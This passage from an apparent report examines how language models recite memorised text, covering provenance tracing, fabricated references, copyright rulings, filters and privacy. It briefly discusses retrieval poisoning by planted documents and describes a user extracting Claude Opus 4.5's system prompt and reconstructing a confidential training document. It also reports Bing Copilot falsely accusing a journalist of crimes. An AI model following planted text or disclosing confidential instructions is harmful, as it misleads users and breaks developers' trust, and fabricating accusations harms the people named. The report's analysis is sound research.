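Memory can also mislead a model when a question closely resembles a familiar one. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took simple puzzles in Chinese and changed each one slightly so that it had a completely different answer. In one original puzzle, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, they drive away from each other and never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the changed version wrong in both Chinese and English translation.

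| Model | Original | Changed | Changed, told to read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

*Share of 158 text problems answered correctly, in per cent, averaged over five attempts.*

A sensible reader might take the changed wording for a typing error, so the researchers also tested the models after telling them that the problems were correct and should be read literally. The average drop from the original problems to the changed ones was still 47 points, compared with 52 without the instruction. Models with long reasoning did no better on the changed problems than models without it.

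The drop probably overstates the effect of memory. The researchers picked original problems that leading models could solve well, and some of the changed problems may be harder. They also did not check the answers against any training text. "Recitation" here means defaulting to a familiar solution, not necessarily copying a passage.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the leading models of 2026. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) later found a similar weakness in small models. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 74.8% on ordinary problems but 41.2% when a problem set a rule that contradicted what it had learned, and a model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

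Searching for the problem about the two cars might not help, because the search would probably return the ordinary version. The model has to identify how the question differs from the familiar version, whether it recites that version from memory or retrieves it.

### Cost and bad documents

RECITE's 20 recitations require far more writing than reading one retrieved passage. If each has 150 tokens, the model writes 3,000 tokens and then reads them all again to produce the 20 answers. With retrieval, it reads 150. Companies usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. Suppose a written token costs five times as much:

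| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost in read tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 recitations | 3,000 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| One recitation | 150 | 150 | 900 |
| One retrieved passage | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Five retrieved passages of 900 tokens | 0 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

*The table leaves out the question, the worked examples, the final answers and the search itself.*

On these assumptions, 20 recitations cost 120 times as much as one short retrieved passage. But a single recitation costs a fifth as much as the five long passages that Singh and colleagues supplied, so retrieval isn't always cheaper.

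Writing a passage is also slower than reading one, because a model produces tokens one at a time but can process a supplied passage all at once. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion weights took 70 seconds per question with GenRead. Reading takes time too, and retrieved text almost doubled the response time of a smaller model.

Retrieval also needs an index, which someone has to keep up to date. For a collection of 20 billion tokens, Singh and colleagues estimate that the search data takes about 4 GB and the text up to 80 GB. Preparing that index took about a quarter as much computation as training their largest model. A model answering from memory needs no index or connection and has no search delay.

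Relying on memory also avoids bad search results. In tests by Mallen and colleagues, irrelevant passages caused most of the harm from retrieval. An attacker can also plant a document to mislead the model. *DenialRAG* (2026) reports that such documents can override a model's memorised knowledge, though newer models may resist better because they check claims against memory. A model without search can't be misled by pages planted after its training, but its training data can still contain false pages.

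It makes sense, then, to decide question by question whether to retrieve. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of question and retrieved text only when the subject's popularity fell below it. Their best version combined GenRead with retrieval and reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. For GPT-3, selective retrieval could also halve the cost. Popularity is easy to look up, but it doesn't indicate whether a fact has changed recently, such as a famous person's job.

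## Can a recited passage be traced to its source?

Anyone can search for the wording of a recited passage, and a match shows that the text exists somewhere. Finding out which training documents led the model to write it is much harder, because it requires the training data and usually the model's weights, and the methods give only estimates. A model can also name a source, but when it works from memory it often makes one up.

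### One sentence, ten documents

A question about where a passage came from can mean three different things:

- Existence: does the wording appear in some document?
- Support: which document backs up what the passage states?
- Cause: which training documents led the model to write it?

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one of the open OLMo models wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". A search of the model's training data found ten documents containing exactly those words. The search tool retrieves at most ten documents for any one phrase, so there may be many more.

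A search of the training data can show that it contains a recited sentence, but not which document caused the model to write it. Suppose ten documents contain the sentence, and the developers delete one and train the model again. The model would almost certainly still write the sentence, because the other nine documents remain, along with every page that gives the same fact in other words. The same is true whichever document they delete, so no single document is necessary, although deleting all ten might make a difference.

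A page that contains the sentence word for word doesn't necessarily support it. For example, a quiz might print the sentence under "true or false?" A page can also support the sentence in different words, such as by stating that Seattle put up the tower for its 1962 exposition.

Most of the available methods need something that only a model's developer usually has:

| Method | What a good result shows | What it requires |
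|---|---|---|
| Searching the web or a library catalogue | The text or the cited work exists | Nothing special |
| Searching the training data for exact matches | This wording is in the training data | The full training data |
| Training a model to name its sources | The model can link a statement to a document that supports it | Labelled documents and the ability to train the model on them |
| Estimating influence | Which documents probably push the model towards this output | The weights and the training data |
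| Retraining without certain documents | Whether those documents made a difference | The training data and enough computing power to train again |

### References from memory

When a model without a search tool is asked for the source of a recited passage, it writes the reference from memory too, so the reference needs checking just as much as the passage.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give real references without web search. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply it in full. They then looked up every title in four bibliographic indexes and counted a reference as fabricated if they found no paper with that title.

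Fabrication ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of requests. Of the references it supplied, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom declined, fabricated 13.0%. The five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses and got every checked detail right in 31.8%. In the rest, they either declined or named a real paper but got some detail wrong.

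Even when the title was real and the identifier led to the right paper, the list of authors was correct in only 51.7% of references, compared with 97.1% for the journal and 95.8% for the year. Typically, the model gave the right first author and made up the others. This may be because papers usually cite each other as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears in the training data far more often than the full list. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%.

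Fifty of the 69 missing references were fabrications that had already appeared in print. The models rarely reproduced them, and the identifiers overlapped in only 0.1% of cases. So the models were mostly inventing new references rather than reciting published fabrications, and a newly invented reference has no single source to find. These fifty passages may also have been harder than usual because they never had a genuine reference to recover, so the rates could overstate how often models invent references in ordinary use.

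One remedy is to let the model choose the paper and have software write the reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer science papers. With ordinary web search, 28.2% of the finished references were perfect. When the model had access to a database of computer science papers, 47.1% were perfect if it wrote out the records itself and 82.7% if software copied them directly into a file. Direct copying introduced no errors into the records, but 15.7% of the references were still for the wrong paper because some descriptions fitted several papers.

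A real paper may also fail to support the statement that cites it, which Topaz and colleagues did not test. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this, but with supplied sources instead of memory. It gave 14 models sections of clinical guidelines and asked them to back up every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, as judged by another language model. Searching the same sections for better quotations raised this to 85.1%, so for most of the unsupported claims, the evidence was there but the model had quoted too little of it. A model reciting from memory could have the same problem even if its quotations were genuine.

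### Searching the training data

OLMoTrace searches for a model's exact wording in all of its training data, which for the largest OLMo model is 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Reading it all for every query would take far too long, so the software uses an index, prepared in advance, that lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary by opening it in the middle, choosing the half that must contain the word, and repeating. About 40 steps are enough for a trillion positions, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

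The search has three main stages:

1. From each position in the output, the software finds the longest stretch of text that also occurs in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence, and the software drops any that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to be stock phrases. For each stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the training data and keeps the lowest results, which favours long stretches with rare words. For an output of 458 tokens, the average in one test, it keeps 23.
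3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25, according to the words they share with the question and the whole answer.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. A match proves that the wording is in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. Many of the documents are off topic. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated the top document as relevant in 63.3% of cases.

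Because matches stop at the end of a sentence, the tool doesn't directly show whether a model copied a whole paragraph. A user would have to check that one document contains all the sentences in the same order. If the sentences are common, that document may not be among the ten the tool fetches for each one.

Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes testing OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many programs share. OLMoTrace did well on excerpts of seven tokens, but for longer ones the true source no longer ranked first. Altered names and dates would break up the match for a recitation too, so a failed search rules out exact copying but not a close copy with errors.

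Anyone can run this search on OLMo's training data. The developers of the leading commercial models keep their training data secret, so only they could search it.

### Training a model to name its sources

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to identify the sources of its knowledge. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each one a label made from parts of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on all the labelled documents. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and name the right label, and tested it on the other half.

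Putting the label only at the start or end of a document worked badly. With the label after every sentence, the model named the right document for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, but this made the training text about 80% longer. Another version needed the label only once, at the end of the document, because after answering, the model recited the rest of the document until it reached the label, using recitation to find the source rather than the answer.

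Each fact in this collection appears in only one document, apart from reshuffled copies with the same label. The document that supports an answer is therefore also the one the model learned it from. In real training data, a fact rarely appears in only one document, as the sentence about the Space Needle shows.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real documents from Wikipedia, the wider web and scientific papers, and used their titles as labels. They also included fictional documents that the models could not have seen before. During testing, software restricted citations to titles in the collection, so a model could cite the wrong document but not invent one.

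Adding the title to the end of each document did little. The researchers then had language models write questions and answers about the documents. Some questions asked for facts from a named document, and others had answers that cited several documents. After a model with 7 billion weights was trained on these, the share of its citations that were correct (its citation precision) rose from 2.4% to 32.6% on science questions.

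OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had no such training, and nothing restricted it to real titles. It scored 0% on the science questions but 23.0% on questions based on Wikipedia. This difference makes sense because a Wikipedia title is usually the name of the subject, so a model can often guess it. A recitation that names the right Wikipedia page is therefore weak evidence that the model recalled the page.

More repetition helped the model recognise a document but not cite it. In a test on the fictional documents, extra passes over the labelled text raised its success rate at naming a document, when given the full text, from 27.0% to 74.6%. But its success rate at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With the written questions and answers, it reached 95.2% on the first task and 54.2% on the second.

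Huang and colleagues hope that such citations will make it possible to trace outputs back to training data. For most real documents, though, a correct citation shows only that the document supports the answer, not that the model learned the answer from it. On the science questions, the model's answers scored 65.9 out of 100 for correctness without any training on the labelled documents and 66.6 with the full method. So it could already produce most of those answers, which it may have learned from the same papers, from textbooks or from websites. The later training taught it which paper to cite.

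### Which documents made a difference?

Influence estimates address cause more directly. They try to predict how a model's output would change if developers removed a document from the training data and trained the model again. Doing this for every document would mean billions of training runs, so researchers use an approximation instead. For a training document z and an output q, the influence score is

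influence(z, q) ≈ g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient, which lists how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on z, and g(q) is the gradient for the output q. H describes how the error curves as the weights move away from their trained values. Roughly, the score is high when learning z changes the weights in a direction that also makes q more probable.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used a version of this called TrackStar on a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages of its training data. For about 5,400 facts, they compared TrackStar's top ten passages with BM25's. They measured a passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one extra step and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose.

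| | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The passages that best support a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. In one example, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage with the highest influence score is about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. It would be misleading to treat that passage as the source of the answer, since the model may have guessed an Ethiopian city from the name.

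The extra training step is also an imperfect measure of cause, because it shows how a passage would change the finished model rather than how it changed the model during the original training. If the model learned a fact from a page early in training, training on that page again may have little effect. However, TrackStar found more supporting passages as models grew and trained for longer, so the passages that influence an answer and those that support it may overlap more in today's much larger models.

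Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence estimates against retraining. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that link two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. It got about 660 right. They then removed the sentences that contained both names for each of those facts, along with many that contained only one, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model missed only 261 of the 660. The filter probably overlooked some sentences, but a model can also work out a fact from indirect evidence, in which case no single document is the source.

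The removed sentences clearly mattered for the 261 facts that the second model missed, but at most 26% of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores contained both names. The best result for a model trained on other text was 35%. With one method, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the names, such as Paris but not France. Some of those may have influenced the answer, since the retraining also removed many such sentences.

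These models were tiny by current standards, but earlier work gives similar reasons for caution. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that, on two datasets, models trained on examples chosen by influence scores did worse than models trained on examples chosen by a simpler similarity measure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the training data. Influence scores are a reasonable way to find documents worth examining, but weak evidence that a particular author's work produced a particular passage.

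### The Claude training document

Sometimes an outsider has no document to compare a recitation with. In late 2025, Richard Weiss was extracting Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, and some outputs included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss as saying that an experienced user would first suspect a hallucination. But when Weiss regenerated the response ten times, the only difference was one missing remark in brackets.

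According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss then reconstructed the full text from the outputs of several copies of the model. The text was about 14,000 tokens long and described how Anthropic wanted Claude to think and behave.

The agreement between outputs was good evidence that the model was not improvising. Improvised details tend to change from one output to the next, as the home city of Local H did in UL2's recitations. If Weiss's section was 500 tokens long, ten versions with one difference would mean about one departure in 5,000 tokens, so the model must have given nearly every token a probability close to 1. This only holds if the software was sampling, since greedy decoding would repeat even an invented text.

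Agreement between the copies could not show where the text came from, because the model might have memorised a real document or learned a fixed way of describing its values from many separate examples. It also could not show that the details were right, since every copy could repeat the same mistake. Searching the web would not have settled the matter either, because a confidential document has no public copy, so an accurate recitation would have looked the same as an invention.

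In early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text "is based on a real document" and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the desired output. Only someone with inside knowledge could have confirmed this. It establishes that the document existed and makes it by far the most likely cause of the recitation. But Askell also wrote that the extracted versions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful". Readers can't tell from this overall judgement which sentences are wrong.

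Even Anthropic might find it difficult to trace an individual sentence. In January 2026, the company announced a new constitution, a public statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, explains that Claude uses this document to write further training data, including material that teaches the constitution itself. If the company did the same with the earlier document, a recited sentence could come from the original or from any of the texts based on it.

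Readers can partly check the recitation against the published text, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the published text at over 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times the length of the extracted text. Two Anthropic employees who shared the announcement on a forum wrote that the published text contains almost all of the earlier content and many additions.

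If a distinctive sentence appears in both the recitation and the published constitution, the model almost certainly recited it correctly, because the recitation came out weeks earlier. A mismatch is harder to interpret. If a recited sentence is missing from the constitution, the model may have invented it, or Anthropic may have later cut or reworded it, since Askell said in December that the document was still changing. A passage that appears only in the constitution may be new, or the model may have left it out. A proper check would compare the recitation with the exact version Anthropic used in training.

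The same experiment would be less informative with a newer model. Anthropic has released the constitution for anyone to copy, and Weiss's version is online too, so a model that recites either text may have learned it from the web.

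## What does copyright law say about text repeated from memory?

A passage that a model recites can infringe copyright if it reproduces enough of a protected text. A German court has held that a model's weights can be an infringing copy too. An English court rejected a similar claim about an image generator, and American courts haven't decided the question. Neither ruling concerned a product designed to recite.

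Copyright owners can avoid much of the problem of tracing memorised text to its source. If ten websites in the training data print the same song, the songwriter doesn't need to prove which one the model learned it from, because all ten are copies of one work. The owner still has to show that the text derives from that work rather than being written independently, but a long verbatim match leaves little doubt.

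### A copy in the output and a copy in the weights

Copyright covers the wording of a text but not the facts in it. Anyone can write that Heisenberg published the uncertainty principle in 1927, but copying a biographer's page about it may infringe copyright.

If a model recites that page, there are two possible copies. One is the passage in the output, which a court can compare with the original. The other is whatever in the weights made the output possible. If that counts as a copy, the company running the model would be keeping one on its servers, and everyone who downloaded an open model would be making another, even if nobody ever asked for the page. Filtering the output wouldn't change that.

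Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorised. In their view, the copying happens during training, and a regurgitated passage is only a symptom of it. Their claim covers only works that the model can reproduce nearly exactly and in substantial part, not everything in its training data. The US Copyright Act gives them some support, because it defines a copy as an object from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", if necessary with the help of a machine. A DVD, for example, is a copy of a film even though people need a player to watch it.

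The usual reply is that weights contain statistical relationships between tokens, not works. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that models don't store text the way a hard drive does, although they can reproduce exact training content. The reply seems right for most books, since most models can reproduce almost nothing of them. It is much less convincing for the first Harry Potter book, because Llama 3.1 70B can write out almost all of it, which means the statistics in its weights serve the same purpose as a compressed file of the book.

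Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a practical approach and find that a model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely result under current law. (Cooper co-wrote both papers. Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of these lawsuits, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

A court taking this approach would have to decide how easy extraction must be. Extraction tests usually supply the opening words of a text, while most people ask a question. A work that the model repeats in reply to a plain question is easy to extract by any standard, and the leading European case involved this kind of output.

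### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that its chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in response to simple queries. The court largely agreed in its ruling of 11 November 2025.

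The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* explains that the court was convinced GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained song lyrics in reproducible form, and that it treated this memorisation as reproduction under copyright law. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its models store no particular text and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also rejected the argument that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports the court's view that simple prompts don't shift liability to the user.

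OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. The court considered that a memorised lyric no longer serves any such analysis and remains in the model as a reproduction. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* also quotes a passage describing the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%".

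If the software samples its output, a small difference in the probability of each correct token greatly changes how often a memorised text comes out exactly. A 200-token lyric would come out exactly in about 13% of attempts at 99% per token and in about 82% at 99.9%. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it would come out exactly every time in both cases. A legal test based on how easily a text comes out therefore depends partly on a setting that the operator can quickly change.

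The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in the model and in its outputs. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. OpenAI also had to disclose its revenue from the reproductions and pay damages.

The court dismissed GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. These rights protect a person's reputation, among other things. According to the law firm MME (2026), the court did not consider the hallucinated changes a serious enough intrusion into the songwriters' professional lives. So an author whose words a model garbles may have a good copyright claim but no separate claim about the garbling.

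The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the appeal was still pending when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported on another GEMA victory on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law, the court again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction. It also applied American law to the training done in the United States, and rejected Suno's defence there. The Suno judgment isn't final either, and it came from the same chamber, so it adds little evidence of what other judges will think.

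### The opposite answer in London

In the same month as the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court held that the model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because its weights did not store or reproduce them.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed that the model output nine specific texts. Getty dropped its claim about outputs during the trial, and its remaining argument was mainly that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying the pictures. Memorisation also varies from work to work, so a court could accept the evidence in both cases and conclude that a model contains "Daddy Cool" but not a particular photograph of a football match. The rulings disagree mainly over whether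 something can be a copy when the work exists in it only as numbers that help to generate an output. An English case about a heavily memorised text would test that question much better than Getty's did.

### Books, newspapers and lyrics in American courts

American disputes depend mostly on fair use, a defence that courts assess by weighing the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether fair use covers training language models.

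In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training Claude on books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use. As Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains, building a permanent library from pirated copies was not fair use. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books, so the court did not decide whether a model's output can infringe copyright. The parties later settled.

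In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also found fair use, but mainly because the 13 authors who sued had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. The ruling binds only those authors, and McDermott quotes the judge's warning that it "stands only for the proposition that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract training text.

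The lead plaintiff was Richard Kadrey, and the extraction experiments described earlier recovered very little of his novel *Sandman Slim*. J. K. Rowling, whose first Harry Potter book Llama had memorised heavily, was not a plaintiff. The finding that Llama copied little from the plaintiffs' books is therefore almost no evidence about the books it has memorised best.

Neither ruling decided whether a memorised text makes the weights a copy. Courts have rejected the broader argument that a model is automatically a derivative work, or adaptation, of everything it was trained on. In 2024, another court rejected the claim that every output of such a model infringes. Copyright owners therefore have to compare particular outputs with particular works, as *The New York Times* did in its complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Lemley and Cooper, a court refused in 2025 to dismiss the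 claim that the models' outputs were substantially similar to the newspaper's articles. The refusal lets the claim go forward but does not decide whether it is right.

The case closest to recitation is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over Claude's use of 499 works. Much of the case has been about who is responsible when a user asks for lyrics. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she did so because the publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask for lyrics. After the publishers amended their complaint, Lee let the claims proceed in October 2025, finding it plausible that Anthropic had knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and had profited from it, Loeb & Loeb report.

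Both sides then asked for a ruling without a trial. Anthropic says that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It also argues that it had no particular need for these lyrics among billions of other works. The publishers reply that the second argument undermines Anthropic's fair use defence, and that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

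Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing on 21 October 2026, Lee seemed open to the idea that training on lyrics is fair use, and that "mash-up" lyrics might be too. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge* reports that at a second hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs. *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, on the tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists no decision yet.

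Those categories matter for recitation too, because the recited Chinese statutes included exact copies, light rewordings and blends of two provisions, which a court could easily treat differently. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the claims against Anthropic and its chief executive in early November 2026 but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

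### A summary of a Hungarian news article

*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reproduced its news articles. The dispute is about retrieval rather than memory, because Gemini fetches articles from the web to answer questions, but it is also relevant to how closely a chatbot's answer may follow a text.

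In an opinion published on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the CJEU how to rule. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he would let chatbots report the facts in an article. But he thinks an answer may infringe copyright if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. He also considers whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.

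Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He still addresses them, and concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that developers still may not take texts from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. This limit could matter a lot for models trained on Books3.

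The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) isn't binding, and the judges have only begun their deliberations. Szpunar also describes some of his views on hypothetical matters as provisional. But his suggested test for outputs would suit recitation well, because it would allow a recited passage that supplies a date in the model's own words, but not a recited article that replaces the original.

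### When the developer asks for the recitation

No court has ruled on a system like RECITE, so everything about how the law would treat one is inference from these other cases.

Someone who types "What are the lyrics of…" is asking for the text. In RECITE, the user asks a question, such as where a film director lives, and the developer prompts the model to recite a passage. It would be very hard to argue that RECITE's users cause the copying. Szpunar would hold a chatbot's provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent to its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against that use. A product that routinely recites protected articles seems to meet the first condition.

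The developer could reply that the prompt is meant to produce a useful passage, not an exact copy. That is quite plausible for GenRead, since Yu and colleagues only wanted documents that led to the right answer. The defence would be weak for a model trained to quote, like the one in *Verifiable by Design*. That model learned to quote Wikipedia, which anyone may reuse under its licence, but a company that trained a model to quote a newspaper's archive could hardly claim that the copying was accidental.

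Even a short recitation can infringe copyright. A recited passage is often about 100 words, which is a tiny part of a novel but may be most of a short poem or news item. In a 2009 case about newspaper monitoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that even an 11-word extract can be protected if it expresses the author's own creative choices. American law also has no fixed word count below which copying is always allowed.

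RECITE's 20 passages are intermediate text that the software can delete once the model has answered. The user may see only the answer, "Greenwich Village". Hiding the passages removes the most obvious harm, because a passage that nobody reads can't replace the original. In the United States, this would probably strengthen a fair use defence, as the two California rulings excused copies made only to train a model. However, the passages are still copies, even if they are temporary. Szpunar treats the technical copies made during retrieval as a separate issue from the answer, and finds them legally relevant or freely permitted depending on the circumstances. Keeping the passages in a log, or showing them to the user as evidence, would weaken the argument that they are only temporary.

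Hiding the passage also doesn't remove it from the model's weights. If the Munich court is right, memorising a protected text in the weights is itself an infringement, even if the model never recites it.

It is safest to recite texts that nobody owns, such as old books and most statutes, but it isn't always obvious which texts those are. Emily Wilson's 2017 translation of the *Odyssey* is under copyright although Homer's original is not, and a model asked for the opening lines might produce either. Wikipedia is free to reuse if the user gives credit and shares adaptations on the same terms. Models have trouble naming their sources, so a model that recites an article accurately may still break the credit condition by naming the wrong page or no page.

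### Filters against copied output

Developers can't easily remove one text from a trained model, so most safeguards act on the model's output. The Munich court accepted that compliance might be technically difficult but still put the duty on the provider. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests internal rules, output filters, licences and retraining of later versions. In January 2025, the court in *Concord* approved an agreement that requires Anthropic to maintain guardrails against reproducing lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal*.

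When software calls Gemini and the output resembles existing text too closely, Google's filter can stop the response partway and return "RECITATION" as the reason. Google has advised developers who run into this to make their prompts more distinctive and to raise the temperature, which makes sampling more random. A higher temperature lowers the chance of an exact copy, but it also makes wrong names and dates more likely, so this is bad advice for someone who wants an accurate recitation.

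GitHub Copilot, which suggests program code, has let users choose whether to block suggestions that match public code. When blocking is on, Copilot compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and hides any match or near match. When blocking is off, it can show where the matching code appears and under what licence. Showing the match is more useful for recitation, because it keeps the text and adds the source, which the model can't reliably supply from memory.

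Filters that look for long exact matches are easy to miss by accident. Suppose a filter stops any output that shares 50 consecutive tokens with a protected text, and a model recites a 100-token passage with a 5% chance of an error at each token. An unbroken run of 50 correct tokens somewhere in the passage has a probability of

0.95⁵⁰ × (1 + 50 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

The filter would therefore miss about 73% of these passages, even though they match the original on an average of 95 out of 100 tokens. A reader would call nearly all of them copies, and a court might too. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but also block more stock phrases.

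The filter's effect also depends on which text it checks. It misses RECITE's hidden passages if it checks only the final answer. Checking everything the model writes would cover those passages, but the filter can then cut off an accurate recitation before the model has answered, while letting through a passage full of invented details.

A filter that compares strings also can't distinguish a protected pop song from a statute that anyone may copy, unless someone has recorded which texts are free. Even without a filter, a model trained to refuse can wrongly withhold free text, as DeepSeek-R1 did with a public Chinese law. Developers could exempt official texts and old books from both filters and refusals, though they would have to exclude modern translations and annotated editions.

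## What does recitation mean for people named in the training data?

When a model recites a passage about a private person, it can reveal true details outside the setting where that person shared them. It can also produce false details and present them as fact. Available measurements suggest that models can recall few specific facts about most private people, so false details are probably the more common problem. European authorities disagree about whether a model itself contains personal data, and no existing remedy deals well with both harms.

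### A real address and invented crimes

In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely claimed that the German journalist Martin Bernklau was a child abuser who had confessed in court, had defrauded widows and had escaped from a psychiatric institution. It also gave his phone number and home address. Bernklau reports on court cases, and Copilot attributed the crimes he had covered to him. Magnussen and Böhme (2026) use the case in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* to argue that privacy research pays too much attention to leaks and too little to false statements.

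Two older ideas help to separate the harm of disclosure from the harm of distortion. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum judges a disclosure by whether it suits its setting, so an address that is harmless on a club's membership list can be dangerous next to an accusation. The legal scholar Daniel Solove also counts distortion as a privacy harm, because false or misleading information changes how other people treat someone. In Bernklau's case, the accusations made it more dangerous to disclose his real address, and readers could use the address to identify which Martin Bernklau the accusations were about.

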